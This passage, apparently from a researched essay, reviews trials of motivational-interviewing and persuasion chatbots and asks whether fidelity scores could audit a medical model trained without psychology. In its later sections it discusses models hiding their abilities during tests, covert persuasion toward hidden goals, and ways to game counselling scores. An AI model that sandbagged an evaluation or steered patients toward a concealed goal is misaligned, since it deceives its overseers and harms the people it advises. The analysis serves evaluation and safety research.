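The same limit applies to a larger smoking trial now under way at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing (TAMI)*, the researchers plan to enrol 440 primary care patients who smoke daily. They randomly assign half to a chatbot called TAMI for six months and half to a handout on ways to quit, and assess everyone at three and six months. Up to twice a week, TAMI texts people who are still smoking to invite them back. It helps those who are ready to quit choose treatments and set a date.

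The trial has not reported results. Biotech Hunter's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* gives the trial's start date as 22 September 2025 and its expected completion as 31 May 2027, and UCSF's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing Randomized Controlled Trial* lists both clinics as still accepting patients. The team has also not yet published the outcomes of a pilot in which 39 smokers used TAMI and 41 received usual care.

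*Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot version of TAMI that chose each reply from a table of 385 reflections that clinicians had checked in advance. One program sorted each message from a smoker into one of 77 topics, such as cost or bad breath, and another classified it as strong or moderate change talk, strong or moderate sustain talk, or neutral. TAMI then replied with the reflection for that combination. Borsari and colleagues want to add a large language model, which could respond to more than the latest message.

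Because TAMI chooses its replies this way, it could score almost perfectly on adherence to MI and still counsel badly. Several of the nine pilot users the team interviewed said it misunderstood them or ignored what they said. If TAMI classifies a remark about money as one about stress, it will produce a well-formed reflection of something the smoker never said. A program that only counts reflections would give it full credit, although a human coder rating empathy should notice the error.

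The trial may also be too small to detect the effect one would expect from MI. If 10% of the usual-care group quit, 220 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to about 20%. Cochrane's best estimate for MI compared with other help with quitting would mean a rise to only 12% or 13%. TAMI's reminders and quitting plans might well raise the rate further, but that additional increase would not be due to MI.

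### Which trials can link fidelity to outcomes

A trial can link the two only if it measures both and if fidelity differs enough between sessions or between versions of the chatbot.

| Study | Fidelity measure | Control | Outcome | Can fidelity and outcome be linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues (MIBot) | Automated coding, 98% consistent with MI | None | Confidence, importance and readiness after a week | No, fidelity hardly varied |
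| He and colleagues | Users' ratings of the chatbot's style | Confrontational chatbot | Intention to quit, straight after | Yes, between versions, with little or no effect |
| *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* | Modules completed, no coding for MI | Links to government websites | Vaccine attitudes for six months | No |
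| Bak and colleagues | Counts of MI techniques | Same model with a plain prompt | Dietary intention, straight after | Partly, since the versions also differed in other ways |
| Chen and colleagues (six medication trials) | None listed | Standard care | Medication-taking | No |
| UCSF (TAMI) | Pilot replies checked in advance for MI | Handout | Assessments at three and six months | No results yet |

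## Direct measurements of how far chatbots change people's minds

Some researchers study persuasion without focusing on counselling methods. They give a language model a goal, such as getting a parent to vaccinate a child, and measure how far people move towards it. These experiments come much closer to measuring persuasive capacity than trials of MI chatbots do. The most persuasive models in them argue openly and at length.

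### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose a goal and write it into the model's prompt.
2. Participants rate their opinion or intention, usually from 0 to 100.
3. A program randomly assigns each participant to a persuasive conversation or to a control, such as a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.
4. Participants give their rating again, or get a chance to act, for instance by signing a petition.
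5. In some experiments, the researchers contact participants again weeks or months later.

The result is a difference between two averages:

effect = average afterwards with persuasion − average afterwards in the control group

Researchers usually adjust the difference between the persuasion and control groups for participants' earlier ratings, which makes the estimate more precise. Regression to the mean cancels out because it affects both groups equally, but participants' wish to please does not, because only the persuasion group knows which answer the chatbot argued for.

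A researcher could delete every transcript and still calculate this effect, whereas a MITI score comes from the transcript alone.

A study that uses a neutral chat as the control measures the whole influence of the chatbot conversation, while one that uses a leaflet measures what the conversation adds to written facts.

### Vaccine chatbots against written material

Two large trials used both kinds of control to study the vaccine against HPV, a common virus that causes cervical and other cancers. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain with at least one eligible child not known to have had the vaccine. Some parents read official health material and others chatted with GPT-4o, each for at least three minutes, while the rest received no message. One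 version of the chatbot wrote in its default style, and the other kept its replies conversational and under about three sentences.

An earlier account of the trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), gives the results in points for the 930 parents in its main analysis. The table shows how much more likely parents thought they were to vaccinate than parents who received no message did.

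| | Straight after | 15 days later | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | +12.3 | +7.2 | +7.4 |
| Default chatbot | +10.3 | +2.8 (not significant) | +3.9 (not significant) |
| Conversational chatbot | +7.1 | +2.4 (not significant) | +1.8 (not significant) |

Only the written material still had a significant effect at 45 days. It significantly outperformed the conversational chatbot, but its lead over the default chatbot could be due to chance. No intervention significantly increased the number of children vaccinated. The estimated increases were one to three percentage points, give or take about four, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

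*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial, with 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points, and a government brochure raised it by 8.0. For daughters, the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. Neither difference between the conversation and the brochure was significant. The conversation did produce more rises of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

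The time people spend may matter as much as the format. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial by H. G. Xu's group in which GPT-4 Turbo beat a brochure by about four points, but parents talked to the chatbot for 12 minutes on average and had to spend only one minute on the brochure. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a trial in Chinese schools that did change behaviour. Parents who could consult a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks were almost four times as likely to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters as parents who got nothing.

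In both large trials, a leaflet raised intentions about as much as the better chatbot did, without the reflections, affirmations and questions used in motivational interviewing. Most of the chatbots' effect in this setting may therefore have come from the facts they supplied.

Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether MI scores predicted persuasion. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 449 of the conversations for adherence to MI and for five of its techniques, then checked which ratings were associated with a higher intention to vaccinate. Ratings for overall adherence and reflective listening were not. Each extra point for affirmation, on a four-point scale, was associated with an intention about 10 points higher. Each extra point for "sharing knowledge" (asking what the parent knows, giving facts and asking for a reaction) was associated with an intention about 8 points higher.

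These are only correlations, and they could arise partly because a parent who is warming to the vaccine gives a chatbot more to affirm. Overall adherence also varied too little to predict much, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The researchers did not systematically check the ratings against human coders, and the ratings look generous. Both versions of the chatbot had instructions to persuade parents "very effectively". The default version, which wrote about 150 words per turn, scored higher on MI adherence than the one that wrote about 50.

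### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding comparison with people comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either a leading AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The human persuaders had cash incentives. The elite debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

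| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies clearly outperformed the AI.

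The researchers then tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

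Direct tests can also distinguish between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models were all more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. MITI ratings, by contrast, cluster near the top of the scale when models are well prompted.

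### Facts against listening

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and reply length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

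But this doesn't prove that claims are what persuade people, because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies at once. Coaching also led debaters to make 54% more claims without significantly improving their results. I estimate from that increase that they still made only about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI that they tied with.

Experiments that change only the model's instructions give firmer evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) compared eight prompting strategies in conversations with 76,977 people, and telling the model to supply information was the most persuasive. In other researchers' tests on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters*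 (2025).

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested versions of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. A version that tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief much less than the others. A version that was not told to persuade, and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the original. Warning people that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

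There is less evidence on listening. In deep canvassing, canvassers ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging before they make a case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. In 71% of conversations in their own study, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The researchers also cite a study in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

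Neither result is a test of MI. The persuaders chose and reported their own strategies, and the 71% combines listening with storytelling. Listening well for a few minutes before arguing for a policy also differs from MI, in which a counsellor spends the session drawing out the client's own reasons. Interaction may matter less than one would expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found little evidence that interaction or personal tailoring added much to the effect of a single generic message.

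### How the MITI would score a persuasive model

A model that persuades with facts could do badly on the MITI because of its global ratings. Supplying the reasons for change earns a 1 on Cultivating Change Talk, so even with a 4 on Softening Sustain Talk the technical score would be (1 + 4) / 2, or 2.5, which is below "fair". The facts might not be coded as Persuade, the code for open persuasion, because neutrally stated facts count as Giving Information, which doesn't affect the summary scores.

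If the model argues openly instead, the MITI would show that it argued but give little indication of how much. The unrestricted AI made its 37 claims in six or seven replies, so at one code per turn it could receive at most seven Persuade codes. A coached debater, who made about five claims in five replies, could receive five. The totals would be similar, although the AI made roughly eight times as many claims and changed opinions more.

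### Changing opinions and prompting action

Facts seem to matter less when the goal is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. That figure directly measures persuasive capacity, at least for getting people to sign petitions.

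The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

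Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (0.05). With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The reversal in how well facts worked is more convincing, but the gaps between strategies were small, and every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

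The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but they prompted action mostly among people who already supported it. The woman who skips her blood pressure tablets resembles the second group, because she already agrees that she should take them. More facts about strokes might do little for her, while a plan or a commitment might help more. MI counsellors draw out plans and commitments, so these results are more favourable to MI than those of the experiments on opinions. However, none of the eight strategies was MI or relied mainly on listening.

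### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the topic has to come up by itself. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose.
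- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the difference doesn't show that covert argument is less persuasive per minute of discussion. Patients using a medical chatbot bring up their treatment themselves, so a model with a hidden goal would have many more chances to argue for that goal.

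Reach also limits political campaigns. One firm told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had trained an AI to "deep canvass", sent more than 3 million text messages and held about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. These figures measure use, not persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not shown up in the real world.

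### Persuasion towards harmful goals

The HPV trials tested persuasion toward a goal that most doctors would endorse, so they can't show whether the same model could talk parents out of vaccinating. Evidence from other subjects suggests that models can persuade in either direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them, and others in which it persuaded people to buy things. This supports the assumption that persuasive skill transfers between goals, at least for beliefs and purchases.

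Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this definition, a chatbot can move someone towards a bad goal without manipulating them. An effect size can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, so to measure manipulation, researchers also have to examine what the model said and whether people could have seen through it.

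People seem to be poor at detecting false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A clinician found no errors in 50 HPV chatbot replies from Sehgal and colleagues' trial, and an AI fact-checker judged only 0.4% of the chatbot claims in the larger HPV trial medically inaccurate.

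Accuracy is not the only concern. Sehgal and colleagues told parents that AI is "neutral and nonjudgmental" just before the parents used a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Parents who believed this might have been less wary. Costello and colleagues' result suggests that an honest warning would have changed little, but they tested conspiracy beliefs, not medical decisions.

### Habits

An opinion can change in one conversation, and a vaccination takes one or a few appointments, but a patient with high blood pressure has to take tablets every morning for years, even when they make her dizzy. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that their results might not extend to more demanding behaviour such as vaccination or dieting.

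Fading effects are a greater obstacle for habits than for single decisions. If a chatbot persuades a parent to book an appointment that afternoon, it doesn't matter much if her enthusiasm has gone two weeks later, but a patient persuaded to take her tablets could stop when her enthusiasm fades. Repeated conversations might prevent this, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for research on whether such conversations sustain or compound the effect. Velez and colleagues' eight-week study doesn't answer that question, because the chatbot's arguments were covert and depended on the topic coming up.

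The people in these experiments were also talking to unfamiliar chatbots, often for pay. A patient may use the same medical chatbot for months and come to trust it, which could make it more persuasive. But she also has daily evidence of her own, such as dizziness that continues whatever the chatbot says, and this could make her harder to persuade.

An experiment on a habit would need to randomly assign patients who are ambivalent about taking their tablets to an MI chatbot, a fact-giving chatbot or a neutral one, then track them for several months with pill bottles that record each opening. If the fact-giving chatbot did as well as the MI one, a low MITI score would not indicate that a model can't change what patients do. If the MI chatbot did clearly better, conversational style would matter more for habits than it seems to for opinions.

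## Using fidelity scores to audit a medical model kept from psychology

Nobody seems to have built a medical model without knowledge of psychology, though AI safety researchers have been proposing roughly this kind of system since 2019. If a company built one, an auditor would need to check whether the restriction had worked. MITI scores seem convenient for this, but how much they would reveal depends on what the developers had removed and on how a model could score well without that knowledge.

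### Proposals for systems that don't model people

In "Thoughts on Human Models", Kumar and Garrabrant argue for AI systems kept from learning about people, mainly because their work is easier to check. They imagine people inspecting an AI's design for a city's transport network and liking it. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have produced a design that only looks good, which is easier than producing a good one. Similarly, a medical model that had learned what doctors find convincing could write an excellent case for a mediocre drug.

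Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers may accidentally build a slightly different system from the one they designed. They consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a bug in a system that knows nothing about people is less likely to turn it into a manipulator.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are hard to avoid. Somebody has to specify what passengers want from a transport network, and even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them. Avoiding human models is harder still in medicine, because trial reports record how many patients stopped taking a drug and why, and pain scores are patients' descriptions of their own experience. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video, but a medical language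 model has to learn from text.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a stricter proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure that it considered nothing else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people, and thinks it could still help cure major illnesses. But it might build other models without the same restrictions, and it could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people.

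STEM AI would never talk to a patient, so a MITI coder would have nothing to score. The audit problem arises only for a compromise model, which talks with patients or doctors but is supposed to understand them poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a different compromise, "Scientist AI", which has no goals of its own but keeps its knowledge of people. It has to judge whether a statement is true when the speaker may be lying or mistaken. A medical model has to make the same judgment whenever a patient says she takes her tablets every day.

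### Filtering the training data

The most practical way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed material and no worse on other subjects. They also resisted learning the removed material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

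Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter medicine out of the training text while keeping biology, removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, which shows that a filter can separate two closely related fields. A model trained on unfiltered text needed one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth.

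Filtering tokens rather than whole documents is useful for psychology because remarks about people's minds are scattered through writing on other subjects. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Similarly, a case report on a failed blood pressure drug might include one sentence about the patient's fear of ending up like her father. Removing the whole report would lose the pharmacology, but keeping it all would let the model learn something about fear.

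Neither team tried to remove psychology or persuasion, and it isn't clear that anyone has published an attempt. Filtering results so far suggest that removing them would be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text, which did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

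Persuasion is probably more like one of these tendencies than like virology. A filter could find the limited set of textbooks and articles that contain the rules of MI. But people also argue, reassure and invoke one another's children in novels, advertisements and letters from doctors. If developers then train the model on users' ratings of its replies, as is common for chatbots, it will also learn what users like to hear. A filter aimed at counselling texts could therefore remove the method and leave much of the ability to persuade. The model's MITI scores would fall, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the restriction had worked.

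### What each part of the MITI would detect

Moyers and colleagues list three uses for the MITI: checking treatment in clinical trials, giving feedback to counsellors, and helping to select people for training or jobs. Auditing a model would be a fourth use, so each part of the MITI needs examining separately.

| Part of the MITI | What a high value seems to require | How a model could get one without it |
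|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Working out what a patient means but has not said | Guesses that would suit almost any patient |
| Partnership | Letting the patient's contributions shape the session | Regular invitations to comment |
| Cultivating Change Talk | Sustained effort to draw out reasons for the goal | Following detailed instructions in the prompt |
| Softening Sustain Talk | Turning the conversation away from reasons against the goal | Never mentioning difficulties to a patient who raises none |
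| Share of complex reflections | Adding meaning to what the patient said | Adding a stock emotion to every remark |
| Reflections to questions | Listening more than asking | A fixed format |

The empathy score comes closest to measuring the knowledge the developers tried to remove, but a coder can't check whether a guess about the patient's unspoken meaning is right. In the invented conversation about blood pressure tablets, the counsellor guesses that the woman doesn't want her children to go through what she went through with her father. The guess sounds perceptive, but it would fit most parents who had seen their own father have a stroke.

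The two technical ratings measure directional effort, not understanding. A model can push strongly towards a goal because its prompt names the goal and describes how to pursue it. A high technical score would be more worrying if nobody had given the model a goal, because the model would then have steered the patient in a direction of its own.

The ratio of reflections to questions is the weakest evidence, because a simple program could reach the "good" level of 2:1 without any representation of the patient's mind. It could repeat every remark in the second person, turning "The tablets make me dizzy" into "The tablets make you dizzy", and add "Can you tell me more?" on every second turn. Its share of complex reflections would be zero, but it could raise that share by adding stock phrases from a table, such as "and that worries you".

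The manual partly guards against rote replies. Coders normally stop counting affirmations after a counsellor has repeated them two or three times, and they can withhold the Seeking Collaboration code from a routine "What do you think of that?" These rules would work better against the simple program than against a language model, which can phrase the same empty remark in many ways. An automated coder that is given only the last few turns might miss the repetition.

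O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar problem with their multiple-choice biology test. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. An auditor could adapt this by moving a model's replies into other patients' transcripts and having coders rate them again. If "That sounds frightening, and your family matters to you" gets the same rating wherever it appears, the rating depends little on understanding a particular patient.

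### No instructions, short instructions and the full manual

A prompt can teach a model the method that the auditor is testing for. Jha and colleagues tried increasingly detailed prompts while preparing their test of ten models, but reported scores only for the final prompt. That prompt explains motivational interviewing at length and tells the model to use its knowledge of "human psychology". In Kiuchi and colleagues' Japanese study, experts gave GPT-4-turbo a higher technical score when it had structured instructions.

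No study seems to have compared a model's scores when it is given no instructions, a short instruction and the full MITI manual. An auditor should test all three conditions, because a score would mean something different in each.

| Prompt | What a high score would suggest | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient's words | The model counsels in this style by default | It doesn't do so by default, but may be able to |
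| "Use motivational interviewing to help her take her tablets" | It learned the method in training | It did not learn the method, or not under that name |
| The full manual | It can apply a written description of the method | It can't apply the description, or is hiding that it can |

A restricted model might well score low with the first two prompts and high with the manual. O'Brien and colleagues found this pattern in biology, where their filtered models failed questions they had to answer from memory but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Such a result would confirm to the developers that the filter had removed knowledge of MI, but it would reassure a hospital less, since anyone who can write the prompt can paste in a counselling manual.

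O'Brien and colleagues blocked much of this open-book ability with "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But none of their defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. Circuit breaking also seems less practical for psychology than for virology, because a medical model with scrambled processing of anything to do with feelings could hardly take a patient's history.

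### Persuasive models that would score low

A model can also steer people's decisions without a high fidelity score, most obviously by supplying facts. It might not even need to work out what a person knows or wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. It will prefer the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns all four, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

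The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one version, but had to find out by asking in the other. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it could see this information and no better than chance if it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When the targets were people, however, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see that information. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for instance by using rhetoric.

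This weakens the case for using Empathy ratings to measure persuasive capacity, and the case for the restriction itself. If persuasion doesn't depend on inferring what someone is thinking, removing psychology from the training data may not remove persuasion. However, o3 was trained without this restriction, and its failure to ask the right questions and use the answers doesn't mean it knew nothing about people. A model trained without psychology might also lack the rhetoric.

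Some evidence suggests that psychological knowledge helps models persuade. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some psychological strategies significantly raised models' success at persuasion, and that training a model to match its strategy to the context raised it further. No strategy worked best in every context. But the experiments also examined how well language models resist persuasion, and people may react differently.

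A model could also score low because it was hiding its ability, if it could tell it was being tested and had a reason to do badly. More transcripts wouldn't solve this. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even strong attacks on a model establish only a lower bound on its worst possible behaviour, and an ordinary conversation is a much weaker test than an attack.

Retraining could help to distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, the knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking soon came back, while the filtered models still lacked it. An auditor with access to a medical model's weights could also train it on unrelated text and then score its counselling again. A sharp rise would suggest that the ability was already there. Training on counselling transcripts would be a more demanding test, but any model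 might learn something from them, so the auditor would have to compare the model's learning speed with that of a model known to lack the skill.

Developers can also corrupt the test without meaning to. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that when people repeatedly reject a flawed system, adjust it and test again, they favour systems that get past the test. A company that retrained its model until the MITI scores fell would be selecting for low scores, and might end up with a model that lectures users instead of reflecting back what they say.

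### How far a score should change an auditor's mind

Suppose that "strong capacity" means being able to move at least 10 in 100 people from one harmless choice to another, and that before any test the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has it. Suppose too that 90% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones get high MITI scores. All these numbers are invented. Among 1,000 such models, one would expect:

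| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No strong capacity | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is capable once its score is known:

P(capable, given a high score) = 270 / 690 = 39%

P(capable, given a low score) = 30 / 310 = 10%

A high score raises the probability that a model is capable only from 30% to 39%, because most incapable models also score high. A low score reduces it to 10%, but an auditor who approved all 310 low-scoring models would still approve 30 capable ones.

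The low score counts against the model being capable only if capable models rarely score low, an assumption that is in doubt because models may persuade with facts. If 60% of capable models scored high, the same share as for incapable ones, the probability that the model is capable would stay at 30% whatever its score. If the most persuasive models tended to lecture, the rate for capable models might be 40%. A high score would then lower the probability to 22%, and a low one would raise it to 39%.

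Putting the full manual in the prompt would probably push the rate of high scores towards 100% for both capable and incapable models. If 98% of capable models and 95% of incapable ones scored high, a high score would raise the probability that a model is capable from 30% to only 31%. Repeating the test would not help much either, since ten low scores are hardly better evidence than one when a model that persuades with facts will score low every time.

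Nobody has measured these rates. To do so, researchers would need a set of models they had already tested directly for influence on people, including some that had failed to influence anyone.

### A better test

A direct test would measure fidelity and behaviour in the same conversations. It needs a choice where neither option can harm anyone, so that a model can argue for both. People who check their blood pressure at home, for example, can record the readings on paper or in a phone app. The experiment could run as follows:

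1. Researchers recruit people who are undecided between paper and the app, and whose doctors consider the two equally good.
2. They write a list of accurate facts in favour of each option.
3. They randomly assign each person to a goal, paper or the app, and to a persuader. The persuader is the restricted model, an unrestricted version of it, or a leaflet. All three use the same facts for a given goal. A further group has a neutral conversation.
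4. Coders who don't know which model wrote the replies score every persuasive conversation with the MITI, using the assigned goal.
5. Four weeks later, the researchers count how many people in each group are using the app.

The measure of steering is the gap between the two directions:

steering = P(uses the app, when the goal is the app) − P(uses the app, when the goal is paper)

A model that makes the app sound attractive whatever its instructions would correctly score zero, because it isn't moving people towards its assigned goal. The leaflet would show how much of the effect comes from the facts. If 62% of people used the app when the model argued for it and 44% when it argued for paper, the model's steering score would be 18 points. If the figures for the leaflet were 57% and 47%, the facts would account for 10 of those points and the conversation for 8. The neutral group would show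 whether the model could push equally well in both directions.

Limiting both models to the same facts isolates conversational skill, but it also hides what may be a medical model's greatest advantage, its ability to find the most persuasive fact for each patient. The researchers should add groups in which both models can use any accurate information. If the restricted model steered people much less effectively than the unrestricted one when limited to the same facts, but just as effectively without that limit, the restriction would have removed a skill that the model didn't need in order to steer people.

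The researchers could also test whether fidelity itself affects steering by randomly giving each model either a short instruction or the full manual. If the manual raised MITI scores by a point but left steering unchanged, the scores would be measuring style. This experiment would provide stronger evidence than a correlation across conversations, where an agreeable patient can raise both the score and the apparent effect.

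Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people per group, or 780 to test one model in both directions. Estimating how often capable and incapable models score high would take many models. If 12 of only 20 incapable models scored high, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. Testing 40 models in all would take about 31,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twice as many for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but following people for four weeks costs more than asking for their opinions.

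The choice between paper and an app is also easier to influence than most medical decisions. A model that can talk someone into using an app might fail to talk a frightened patient out of her tablets. Failing the test would be more informative than passing it, though a model that fails might still persuade patients about medical decisions, because a fear of having a stroke may be easier to appeal to than a preference for paper.

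### What the restriction would cost patients

The strongest argument against restricting a medical model is that many treatments fail because patients don't follow them, and MI seems to help some patients take their medication. There are too few human counsellors to provide this help, and Jha and colleagues argue that language models could extend counselling to places where therapists are scarce. They cite a study that followed clinicians for two and a half years and found that their MI skills differed widely and fluctuated despite continuing supervision.

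A model's ignorance of psychology could also make its medical advice worse. If the 61-year-old woman says she takes her tablets every day but skips three days a week, her blood pressure will stay high. A model that took her at her word might conclude that the drug was too weak and recommend a higher dose, which could make her dizzier when she did take it. A model that understood why patients hide missed doses would ask about them more tactfully. It would also be more likely to notice a patient who was becoming desperate.

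One argument for restriction is that a medical model might talk to millions of patients, most of whom couldn't tell whether its advice served their interests. If its developers, a drug company or an intruder gave it a bad goal, knowledge of each patient's fears could make it much better at pursuing that goal. The restriction would be in place before anyone discovered the goal, unlike a rule that somebody has to enforce. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits is also particularly strong in medicine. Doctors often have to judge a treatment plan by how convincing it looks, and they could rely more on that judgement if the system had never learned what convinces them.

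Patients would lose much less if someone else did the counselling. The restricted model could work out that the drug was causing the dizziness and suggest an alternative, and a nurse could then talk to the woman about her father and about feeling old. If no nurse were available, a separate counselling system could do it, with a goal that the patient and her doctor had agreed on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for biology. Because filtered models can still use information in the prompt, a company could give them sensitive material only when they were working with trusted users. A clinic could similarly supply a counselling manual only for approved sessions.

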